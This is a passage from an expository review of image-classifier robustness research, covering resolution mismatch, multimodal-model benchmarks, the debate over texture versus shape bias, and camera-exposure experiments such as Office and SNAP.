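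The network trained at 128 pixels reached 77.1% on 224-pixel images, about the same as the network trained at 224 throughout. Its training took slightly less time in total, 124 hours on one processor compared with 134. A ResNet-50 can apparently learn from 128-pixel photographs almost everything it needs to classify 224-pixel ones, provided that its last layers adjust to the larger size.

### Dividing the loss on ImageNet

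Touvron and colleagues also trained separate networks at several resolutions and tested each at all the others. Each test size therefore has a matched network, one trained at that size. The table gives accuracy without fine-tuning.

| Test width | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | **63.2%** | 48.3% | 29.4% | 12.6% |
| 128 | 68.2% | **73.3%** | 65.4% | 48.0% |
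| 224 | 55.3% | 75.7% | **77.0%** | 70.5% |
| 384 | 23.8% | 69.6% | 77.7% | **78.2%** |
| 480 | 9.7% | 63.9% | 75.9% | 78.7% |

The network trained at 224 pixels drops from 77.0% to 29.4% accuracy, a loss of 47.6 points, when the test images shrink to 64 pixels. A network trained at 64 pixels gets 63.2% on the same small images, so 33.8 points of the loss are mismatch loss and the other 13.8 count as information loss. The same subtraction works for the other pairs.

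| Change in width | Total loss | Mismatch loss | Information loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 to 128 | 11.6 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| 224 to 64 | 47.6 | 33.8 | 13.8 |
| 384 to 224 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| 384 to 128 | 30.2 | 25.3 | 4.9 |
| 384 to 64 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 15.0 |

Mismatch accounts for between two-thirds and 85% of the loss in every row. The true share may be higher, because a ResNet-50 reduces a 64-pixel image to a 2×2 grid before the final averaging, and a network that kept a finer grid might do better with the same pixels. Objects are also smaller in testing than in training, even for the matched networks. Enlarging the 64-pixel images before testing might correct that without adding any detail.

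Fine-tuning the last layers of the 224-pixel network raised its accuracy on 64-pixel images by 12.3 points, a little over a third of the accuracy lost to the resolution mismatch. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from earlier layers, which detect patterns at sizes that no longer occur.

The first column shows the reverse case. The network trained at 64 pixels scores 63.2% on 64-pixel images but only 9.7% on 480-pixel ones, even though the larger images contain more detail. The whole loss is mismatch loss, since shrinking the larger images to 64 pixels would bring accuracy back to 63.2%.

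These figures can't be applied directly to Pathak and colleagues' results. Touvron and colleagues didn't enlarge the small images, so objects shrank as detail was lost, and much of the mismatch they measured may come from object size. Pathak and colleagues enlarged their images first, which kept objects at their usual size. Information loss should depend less on this choice, because enlarging an image adds no information. But Pathak and colleagues also tested the vision-language models on different classes and at widths down to 16 pixels, a quarter of the smallest width in the ImageNet grid.

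The split also depends on what the labels require. Most ImageNet classes are everyday objects and animals that fill a good part of the picture. When the label depends on a small detail, such as a thin fracture in an X-ray or the shape of cell nuclei in a tissue sample, information loss could begin at a much higher resolution. The relevant quantity for the sampling limit is the number of pixels covering that detail rather than the whole image.

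### Questions about images at twelve sizes

A multimodal model takes an image and a written question and writes an answer. Most recent resolution tests of these models measure question answering rather than classification, so a wrong answer may come from misreading a word, miscounting or faulty reasoning, as well as from failing to recognise an object.

*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,200 questions about images that were all more than 1,344 pixels wide and tall. It dropped any question that two strong models could both answer without seeing the image. It shrank each image to 12 sizes, from 1,344 pixels down to 112 on the longer side, and tested eight models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but how the scores fell as resolution dropped is still informative.

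| Model | 112 | 224 | 448 | 896 | 1,344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0% | 48.2% | 57.1% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 47.4% | 51.0% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2% | 44.5% | 53.2% | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0% | 48.9% | 51.5% | 53.7% | 53.8% |

The effect of resolution varies widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against resolution for each of six kinds. Between 112 and 1,344 pixels, the line rises by 2 points for coarse perception and by 46 points for reading text. Coarse perception needs only an overall impression of the image and is the closest of the six to ordinary classification. The line fits the text results poorly, because accuracy climbs steeply until the letters are clear and then levels off, but the difference is far too large to be an effect of the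 fit. The difference also agrees with the classification results, in which models could do without most of the pixels until objects became very small.

The researchers conclude that models that process images at their original size, such as Qwen2.5-VL, are less stable than models that cut large images into tiles, such as LLaVA-OneVision. They measure instability by adding up every rise or fall in accuracy from one image size to the next, so a model that improves steadily with resolution also counts as unstable. Qwen2.5-VL's changes add up to 29.9 points, but its accuracy rose by 23.7 points overall, so only about 6 points come from accuracy falling and recovering. The same calculation for LLaVA-OneVision gives about 4 points. Most of the difference between the two models' instability scores therefore comes from Qwen2.5-VL gaining more accuracy from larger images.

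Li and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of missing detail from that of input size. They put blank borders around small images, which enlarged the input without adding content. This changed accuracy by about 2 points at most. They then doubled the width of 224-pixel images with a super-resolution program, trained on other photographs to fill in plausible detail. That raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3%, compared with 53.2% for genuine 448-pixel images.

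The program had no access to the original photographs. It used only the 224-pixel image and general patterns in how pictures look, so missing information about the scene can't explain the 2.8 points it gained, which are about a third of the gap between the two sizes. The other two-thirds could be due to missing information or to a limitation of this particular program.

The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on spatial questions with images at mixed resolutions. Its overall accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, but nearly all of the gain was on the kind of question it was trained on, and its accuracy at reading text stayed at 54.0%. The researchers compared the result only with the model before fine-tuning, so the gain may come from practice with spatial questions and have little to do with resolution.

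### Enlarging an image also changes the answers

Enlarging an image by blending its pixels adds no detail and removes almost none, so a model that used images well would give the same answers. Schild and de Melo (2026) tested this in *Can't Find Waldo* with ten multimodal models and 1,000 questions. They enlarged each image by factors from 1.5 to 6 and counted how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

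| Model | Accuracy on original images | Correct answers kept after enlarging |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 49.9% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 60.4% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 49.9% | 77.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 35.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.7% | 68.3% |

Qwen3-VL 8B was the most accurate of the ten models on the original images but kept the fewest correct answers. Several models did slightly better at 1.5 times the original size before declining, much as the ResNet-50 peaked at a test size somewhat above its training size. The cause may differ, though, because many of these models divide a larger image into more patches, each covering a smaller piece of the scene. Schild and de Melo suggest that models work best when each patch contains about as much detail as in training. When an image exceeds a model's patch limit, the software shrinks it again, which can remove real detail.

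Some of the changes have causes other than size. LLaVA 1.5 resizes every image to one fixed size, so an enlarged copy reaches the network at the same size as the original, with only slight differences from the extra resampling. The model still lost a quarter of its correct answers. Either very small changes in pixel values can alter an answer, or some answers vary for reasons unrelated to the image. The figures for the other models probably include some of the same variation.

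Enlarging the images also corrected 30% to 48% of wrong answers, depending on the model. The evidence does not support Schild and de Melo's inference that only a small fraction of errors reflect a real inability to reason about the image. They report 48% for Llama 3.2 with enlarged images, but their other figures imply that a typical alteration corrected only about 17% of its wrong answers. The higher number probably counts a question as corrected if any of the altered copies led to the right answer. Random guessing among four options would produce at least one right answer in five attempts 76% of the time, so occasional success is weak evidence that a model can reason about the image.

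*VLM-RobustBench* (2026), by Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, tests multimodal models on many kinds of image alteration, some applied at three strengths and others either on or off. Its main finding is that the models are highly sensitive to changes in geometry and to resampling. Schild and de Melo summarise these changes as more damaging than changes in light or colour that look much worse to a person. How bad an image looks to people is therefore an unreliable guide to how much accuracy a model will lose.

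## Experiments that separate texture from shape

Blurring or shrinking a photograph removes fine surface patterns but also softens the outlines of objects, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change. Experimenters have tried to separate the two effects by altering texture while keeping shape, or the reverse, at a fixed resolution. MNIST-M doesn't separate them, because it changes more than texture.

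### What counts as texture

A leopard's spots are clearly texture and its outline is shape, but an ear or the spokes of a wheel could be harder to categorize. Many researchers therefore divide shape into *global shape*, the outline and overall arrangement of an object, and *local shape*, the contours of its parts.

Papers differ in how they define texture and shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, and shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. By this definition, many bottles side by side are a texture, although a single bottle has a shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) counts repetitive patterns and fine surface detail as texture, and the contours of parts as local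 shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a texture to repeat in patches of several sizes, and treats any geometric structure that doesn't repeat as shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) has the broadest definition of texture, which includes noise spread over a photograph.

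In a picture of many bottles, Geirhos and colleagues treat the neck of each bottle as part of a texture, while Burgert and colleagues treat it as a local shape. A network that responds to bottle necks could therefore count as relying on texture in one study and on shape in the other.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings. Networks did much worse than people on both. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they may have failed because the drawings were unfamiliar, not because texture was missing. The researchers therefore wanted images that still looked roughly like photographs but whose shape and texture matched different classes.

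The experiment used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. It also used 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects showed many copies of the object together. All four networks in the main test classified every photograph correctly.

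A style-transfer program then combined an object photograph with a texture photograph by repeatedly adjusting an image's pixels to meet two goals. A neural network's responses to the image should resemble its responses to the object photograph, which preserves the layout. The correlations between the network's filters should match those for the texture photograph. These correlations capture which patterns occur together but not where, so they carry over an elephant's skin but not its outline. The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 images. In 80 of these, the shape and texture came from the same category, so only 1,200 contain a conflict.

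Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers converted the networks' answers from ImageNet's thousand classes to the same 16 categories. They then calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

and ignored answers that matched neither cue.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
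| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

For example, the ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant". A separate group of ten people still showed a substantial shape bias even when the researchers told them to ignore shape and click on the texture.

The networks' bias towards texture was weaker when the researchers made the images by filling silhouettes with pieces of texture photographs instead of using style transfer.

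### What training on stylised images changed

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet to test whether a network could learn to use shape instead of texture. They replaced the texture of each ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Training on these images raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

The experiment also included matched training. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The BagNets are modified ResNet-50s that score small patches separately, without using their arrangement. The number in each name is the patch width in pixels.

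| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on stylised images | Trained and tested on stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% |

A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs loses 76.5 points of accuracy when the textures change. A second ResNet-50, trained on stylised photographs, recovers 62.6 of those points. About four-fifths of the loss therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test images, and at most 13.9 points come from information lost in the texture change. The comparison is slightly uneven because the second network had first trained on ordinary photographs.

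BagNet-9 loses 68.6 points and recovers only 8.6. Most of the information was still in the images, since the ResNet-50 classified them far better, but it was spread over distances that BagNet-9 can't combine. The usual subtraction would therefore overstate the information loss, at 60 points. BagNet-9 still reaches 70% on ordinary ImageNet photographs using patches only nine pixels wide.

The researchers also tested the networks on 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Their score is an error rate relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better. The ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 76.7, and one trained on both photographs and stylised images averaged 69.3. The one trained on stylised images alone, which had the 81% shape bias, averaged 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network. It did better than the ordinary network under noise but much worse under defocus blur, where its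 error was 88.8 compared with 74.7.

The blur result fits poorly with Dodge and Karam's suggestion that blur harms networks by removing the textures they rely on. If that were the main reason, a network that relies little on texture should suffer less. But blur also softens contours, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that their network trained on stylised images relied on sharp edges. Because blur reduces texture and resolution together, a drop in accuracy under blur doesn't by itself show that a network was using texture.

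### Why ordinary training favours texture

Convolutional networks can learn shape when the labels require it. Hermann and colleagues trained two of them on images of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

Random cropping during training seems to cause part of the bias toward texture, since a small crop often cuts off an animal's outline but leaves plenty of its fur. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with only central crops, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

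The test images may also favour texture, because style transfer covers the background as well as the object. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, gradually faded the background texture. Once this texture no longer had an influence, every model they tested preferred shape. Because the measured bias reverses when the background changes, it is a poor measure of a fixed property of the network.

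### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also object to the background texture. They add that the texture cues carry colour and pieces of contour as well as texture, and that the icons people clicked on show silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. More broadly, they argue that a conflict between cues shows which one is more prominent in an odd image, while a developer usually wants to know which cues a network needs in ordinary images.

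They therefore removed or weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories.

- *Global shape:* they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- *Local shape:* they did the same with a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object.
- *Texture:* they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
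- *Colour:* they converted the image to grey.

Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written class names instead of icons. The table gives relative accuracy.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With smoothed texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
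| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy on images with smoothed texture but nearly three-quarters on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the networks in the original experiment depended mainly on local shape. A newer training procedure more than doubled ResNet-50's score on images without local shape, so the dependence isn't built into the architecture. The scores of EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 show that newer architectures don't reliably remove it. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

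The comparison between columns is not entirely fair because the edits differ in strength. The researchers measured the edited images and found that the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture, while 6×6 shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. A stronger texture filter would presumably have lowered the 80%.

Comparing people with networks avoids this problem, since both saw the same edited photographs. With texture smoothed, people kept 98% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 kept 80%. So even in the experiment that challenges the claim of a texture bias, an ordinary network depends on texture more than people do.

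The 80% may also be too high, because a ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 photographs with great confidence. Across all thousand ImageNet classes, the average was 62% with smoothed texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

Burgert and colleagues chose the bilateral filter over Gaussian blur because blur damages outlines more. On their measures, Gaussian blur leaves 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape, while the bilateral filter leaves 52% and 80%. Both filters remove some shape along with texture, but the bilateral filter is less like a loss of resolution.

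### Aerial and medical images

Burgert and colleagues applied the same edits to ResNet-50s they had trained from scratch on five collections of aerial and satellite images and five of medical images. Smoothing the texture substantially reduced performance on all five aerial and satellite collections. Shuffling reduced it less there than on everyday photographs. This makes sense for classes such as farmland and residential areas, which consist largely of repeating patterns and have no characteristic outline.

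Medical models depended more on colour. Converting the images to grey substantially lowered accuracy on most collections, though not on chest X-rays, which were grey already. Smoothing lowered accuracy moderately on tissue samples and blood cells but had little effect on photographs of skin and retinas. How much a texture change lowers accuracy therefore depends on what distinguishes the classes, and a result from ImageNet may not apply to satellite or microscope images.

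### Problems with the conflict images and the score

Kim and colleagues tested whether people could recognise both the shape and the texture in the original conflict images. Twenty-two participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The 1,280 images were made from only 48 texture photographs, so each photograph appears in about 27 images on average, and a single unclear one can affect many answers. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

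Another problem is that the test considers only a few of the thousand classes an ImageNet-trained network normally chooses among. If the network's first choice for a picture of a cat is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", leaving out rabbits turns a wrong answer into a correct one. With all labels allowed, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. The effect on the bias score can be much smaller. For a standard ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report a shape bias of just under 20% with all labels and 22% with the short list.

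The score also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

- First network: 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%
- Second network: 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

The two networks have the same shape bias, even though the first recognises neither cue in nine images out of ten and the second always recognises one. Shape bias can also rise when shape recognition stays the same. If the second network's texture answers fell from 20% to 5% while its shape answers stayed at 80%, its shape bias would rise to 80/85, or 94%.

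Something similar seems to happen with networks trained to resist adversarial changes. One of the most strongly protected ResNet-50s has a shape bias of 74% on the conflict images, compared with 22% for an ordinary one. Kim and colleagues also tested both networks on new images that show either shape alone, as white contours on black, or texture alone, as rearranged patches from inside the object. They scored each answer as 1 divided by the rank of the correct class, so second place earns 0.5. The protected network averaged lower than the ordinary one for both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57), so by this measure it had not become better at using shape.

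The ordinary ResNet-50's scores on the shape and texture images are almost equal. The shape images come from ten classes with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, and the texture images from ten others with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. The researchers chose these classes because people and networks recognise them easily. The scores therefore show that the network can use either cue when it is clear, but they are weak evidence of which cue it would rely on in an ordinary photograph of a mug.

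*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which still uses the original conflict images, reports that the balance between shape and texture answers varies significantly from one kind of object to another, so an average over categories hides much of the variation.

### How the two challenges disagree

Kim and colleagues also argue that Burgert and colleagues' method doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still relies on a ratio. Burgert and colleagues had already conceded part of the first point, writing that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that no edit can remove one cue completely without affecting others.

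The second objection is weaker. Relative accuracy is unreliable when a network scores near chance on the unedited photographs, but every network in Burgert and colleagues' comparison scored at least 85% on them.

Kim and colleagues also compared their benchmark with Burgert and colleagues' method on ResNet-50s trained in different ways. They expected training designed to encourage the use of shape to increase the measured preference for shape. Their benchmark showed this increase, but the other method showed either no change or a shift towards texture. This counts against Burgert and colleagues' method only if such training does make networks rely more on shape in photographs, which the measurements are supposed to establish.

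Despite the criticism, both groups find that a standard ResNet-50 doesn't depend overwhelmingly on texture and that models trained on captioned images make good use of shape. The claim that ordinary networks mostly ignore shape therefore looks wrong. However, none of these objections explains the large loss on stylised images.

### Shape bias and accuracy on sketches and artworks

If shape bias is a useful measure, networks that score higher on it should do better when textures change. Researchers have tested this on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 drawings, and ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions.

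Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias step by step with ordinary changes to the training photographs. Each row in the table below includes the changes from the row before it.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | Sketches | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| Blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
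| Larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| More frequent changes and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

Accuracy on sketches rises with shape bias, but most of the gain comes from the first step, colour distortion, which adds 5.7 points on sketches while raising shape bias by only 6.3. The remaining steps raise shape bias by another 36 but add just 2.4 points on sketches. Since sketches have little or no colour, colour distortion may have helped mainly by making the network less dependent on colour.

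*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. Three of them show how little we can learn from the score.

| Training | Shape bias | Artworks and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| Stylised images only | 81% | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| Newer procedure on ordinary photographs | 17% | 41.6% | 28.4% |

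The second and third networks are near opposite ends of the scale but do about equally well on both collections. Across the networks without adversarial training, however, Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate correlation between shape bias and average accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylised images. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy was highest at a shape bias of around 50% and fell on either side. The network with the highest accuracy on both artworks (46.8%) and sketches (32.6%) was trained with a combination of two methods that distort the training photographs in many ways.

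None of these collections changes texture alone. Sketches also remove colour and simplify outlines, and cartoons exaggerate proportions, so a network could rely entirely on shape and still fail on them. Stylised images come closer to changing only texture, but they are artificial.

Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying more on shape makes networks more robust to corruption. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by raising shape bias in a different way. They trained small ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes, adding edge maps (white contours without any surface pattern) or stylised images to the photographs. They counted how many of 100 conflict images each network classified by shape.

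| Added to the photographs | Classified by shape, out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Blends of photographs with stylised edge maps | 22 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps produced the most shape answers and the lowest accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised training helps because it exposes the network to many styles, and that the extra shape bias is a by-product. This is strong evidence against the original explanation for noise, blur and weather effects, but it doesn't settle what happens when the texture itself changes. On stylised photographs, which neither network had seen in training, the one trained with edge maps scored 62.3%, against 42.0% for one trained on photographs alone. The researchers had also randomly altered the edge-map network's internal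 numbers during training to weaken its use of texture, so the edge maps may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers then froze the plain network's filters and used stylised photographs to adjust only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to each filter's output. Accuracy on stylised photographs rose from 42.0% to 68.0%, recovering more than half of the drop from about 87% on ordinary photographs. The network also classified roughly twice as many conflict images by shape, up from 63 to 130 out of 400. The filters hadn't changed, so the network must already have been detecting much of what it needed but giving it too little weight.

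## Photographing the same objects under different light and cameras

To measure what digital edits can't reproduce, researchers photograph the same objects repeatedly while changing the camera, its settings or the light.

### The Office dataset

An early example is the 2010 dataset now usually called Office. Saenko and colleagues photographed the same objects in an office with a high-resolution SLR and a noisier, low-resolution webcam, using five objects from each of 31 classes, such as mugs, staplers and desk chairs. For a third domain, they downloaded about 90 product pictures per class from Amazon. These pictures typically have studio lighting and show the object from one standard viewpoint.

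The program was simple by today's standards. It resized every image to the same width, converted it to grey and found small distinctive patches, such as corners. It then matched each patch to the closest of 800 standard patches and counted how often each standard patch occurred. A nearest-neighbour classifier gave each test image the label of the training image with the most similar counts. The training set had eight images per class if they came from the SLR or the webcam, or 20 if they came from the shop.

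| Training images | Test images | Accuracy on the training domain | Accuracy on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLR | Webcam | 31% | 25% |
| Webcam | SLR | 34% | 14% |
| Shop | Webcam | 33% | 3% |

Random guessing among 31 classes gets 3%, so the shop pictures were no help in recognising objects in webcam images. Differences in pixel count and colour can't explain any of these losses, because every image was resized to the same width and converted to greyscale before the classifier used it. Images from two cameras could still differ in sharpness, noise and contrast, because resizing doesn't remove those differences.

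The SLR and webcam rows also allow a rough test of matched training. On webcam images, the classifier scored 34% when trained on the webcam and 25% when trained on the SLR, so matched training recovers more than the six-point loss. On SLR images, it recovers 17 of the 20 points lost. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between the cameras, and the webcam's noise and low resolution didn't make the objects harder for this classifier to recognize.

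The gap between shop and webcam images is harder to interpret. Training on three webcam images per class gave 43% accuracy on other webcam images, while training on 20 shop images per class gave 3% on webcam images. But the same table lists 23% for what looks like the same webcam training, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The webcam training images may also have shown the same objects as the test images, which would have given them an unfair advantage over the shop images.

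The shop pictures have other problems too. *Domain Separation Networks* (2016) notes that the backpack class contains two laptops and that some classes show the object in only one pose. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) attributes the wrong labels to automatic collection. These problems lower accuracy but are unrelated to the camera or the light. The comparison between the SLR and the webcam is cleaner because both cameras photographed the same objects.

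### What deep features did to the gaps

*DeCAF* (2013) replaced the patch counts with the activations of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. These deep features far outperformed the older ones on Office and removed some of the difference between webcam and SLR images. *One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2013) reports that those two domains had become so similar that adapting between them was no longer necessary.

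Hoffman and colleagues trained a linear classifier on deep features, using the 16 Office classes that also occur in ImageNet, and found that the gap between shop and webcam images remained.

| Labelled images for the classifier | Accuracy on the training domain | Accuracy on webcam images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 shop pictures per class | 80.2% | 54.1% |
| About 1,200 ImageNet photographs per class | 74.5% | 59.2% |
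| One webcam image per class | – | 65.0% |

Accuracy on webcam images was now far above the 6% expected from guessing, but still 26 points lower than on shop pictures. A single webcam image per class helped more than 20 shop pictures. Training on both, with a method that separates patterns common to both domains from those specific to one, gave 72.1% accuracy, so at least 18 points of the 26-point gap were avoidable.

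The advantage of webcam images over ImageNet is less certain. When Hoffman and colleagues used the network's final outputs as features instead, training on ImageNet reached 66.2% and training on one webcam image per class reached 63.1%. The webcam images show only five objects per class. If the researchers chose the training images at random, about a sixth of the test images would show the same object as the training image.

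### How a camera sets its exposure

More recent experiments keep one camera and vary the three settings that control how bright a photograph is.

- *Shutter speed* is how long the sensor collects light.
- *Aperture* is the size of the lens opening. Photographers give it as an f-number N, the focal length divided by the diameter of the opening, so a larger number means a smaller opening.
- *ISO* is how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal.

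The exposure value (EV) combines them:

EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

where t is the exposure time in seconds. In the same light, raising EV by one halves the brightness of the photograph. Photographers call this change one stop.

Suppose a camera at ISO 100 takes one photograph at f/8 for 1/60 of a second and another at f/16 for 1/15 of a second. Doubling the f-number halves the diameter of the opening, so a quarter as much light gets through each second. The second exposure is four times as long, so the total amount of light is the same. N²/t is 64 × 60 = 3,840 for the first photograph and 256 × 15 = 3,840 for the second, so EV is 11.9 for both.

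A photograph at f/16, 1/60 of a second and ISO 400 also has an EV of 11.9, since log₂(256 × 60) is 13.9 and log₂(400/100) is 2. It looks equally bright, but the sensor received a quarter of the light and the camera amplified the signal to compensate, which makes noise more visible. Photographs with the same EV can therefore differ in noise, focus and motion blur.

### One hundred scenes at hundreds of settings

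In *SNAP* (2025), Kotseruba and Tsotsos varied all three camera settings in steps of one stop. They arranged 100 scenes, ten for each of ten classes, on a table covered with grey cloth. The classes included cups, ties, laptops and phones, and each scene contained two to five objects of one class. They photographed each scene with a Canon SLR on a tripod at two light levels, 1,000 lux (roughly an overcast day) and 10 lux (roughly twilight), in a room with no other light.

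At each light level, the researchers took photographs with all 630 combinations of 18 shutter speeds, five apertures and seven ISO values. They discarded photographs that were more than 95% black or white and sorted the remaining 37,558 by how many stops brighter or darker each was than the exposure closest to the camera's automatic choice. Nothing in the scenes moved, so long exposures made the photographs brighter without blurring them.

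Of the 23 existing classifiers tested, two vision-language models did about as well on average as they did on ImageNet, while the other 21 lost between 10 and 50 points. Every network that scored above 80% had at least 200 million weights and had trained on at least 400 million images.

Poor exposure caused much of this loss. All the networks did best within two stops of the reference exposure, where eight of the ten best networks matched or exceeded their ImageNet accuracy. But some errors had other causes. Most ImageNet photographs date from before 2009, and many networks trained on them recognised fewer than 30% of the modern phones in SNAP, often misclassifying them as iPods. A network that recognises only 30% of the phones can't score above about 93% overall, even in good light.

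All the networks were less accurate on photographs that were too dark or too bright, especially the dark ones. Object detectors, which also mark where each object is, did worse on the bright photographs than on the dark ones, so the difference doesn't depend only on the photographs.

SNAP includes no matched training, so it can't fully separate information loss from mismatch loss. But it shows that badly exposed photographs contain more information than most networks use. One large convolutional network, pretrained on captioned images, was right more than 70% of the time even on photographs that were almost completely black or white, so most of these photographs must still contain enough information to identify the object.

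Kotseruba and Tsotsos showed 8,600 of the photographs to 43 people for a fifth of a second each, asked them to name or count the objects, and put the same questions to 13 multimodal models. Photographs more than three stops below the reference exposure looked mostly black, and people's accuracy on them fell to chance, while the models' accuracy fell less. A dark file can contain small differences in brightness that a network can use even though people can't see them on a screen. People did better than nearly all the models on overexposed photographs, so these contained information that the models failed to use.

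### Changed answers to similar photographs

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also checked whether networks produce the same result for similar-looking photographs. They grouped the photographs of each scene by brightness and counted a group as inconsistent if the standard deviation of the results exceeded their mean. Even the five best networks were inconsistent on nearly 10% of the groups, and some networks on more than 20%.

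This measure probably understates how often good networks change their answers. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and a share p of the answers in a group are right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is larger than the mean, p, only when p is less than one half. A group with four right answers out of ten therefore counts as inconsistent but a group with six does not, though the answers vary equally in both.

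On the other hand, the photographs in a group aren't quite identical. They can have very different ISO values, and hence different noise. The exposures also don't fully offset the difference in light. A light level of 1,000 lux is 100 times, or 6.6 stops, brighter than 10 lux, but the researchers' reference exposures for the two levels differ by only six stops. If the light levels were exact, photographs taken in the dim light would be about 0.6 stops darker than the others in their group. These differences may have caused some of the changed answers.

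### Camera settings in the training data

To find out why networks do best at ordinary exposures, Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined 13 popular training datasets with about 1.3 billion images. Digital cameras usually record their settings in the image file, but only about 45 million of the files still had all three exposure settings.

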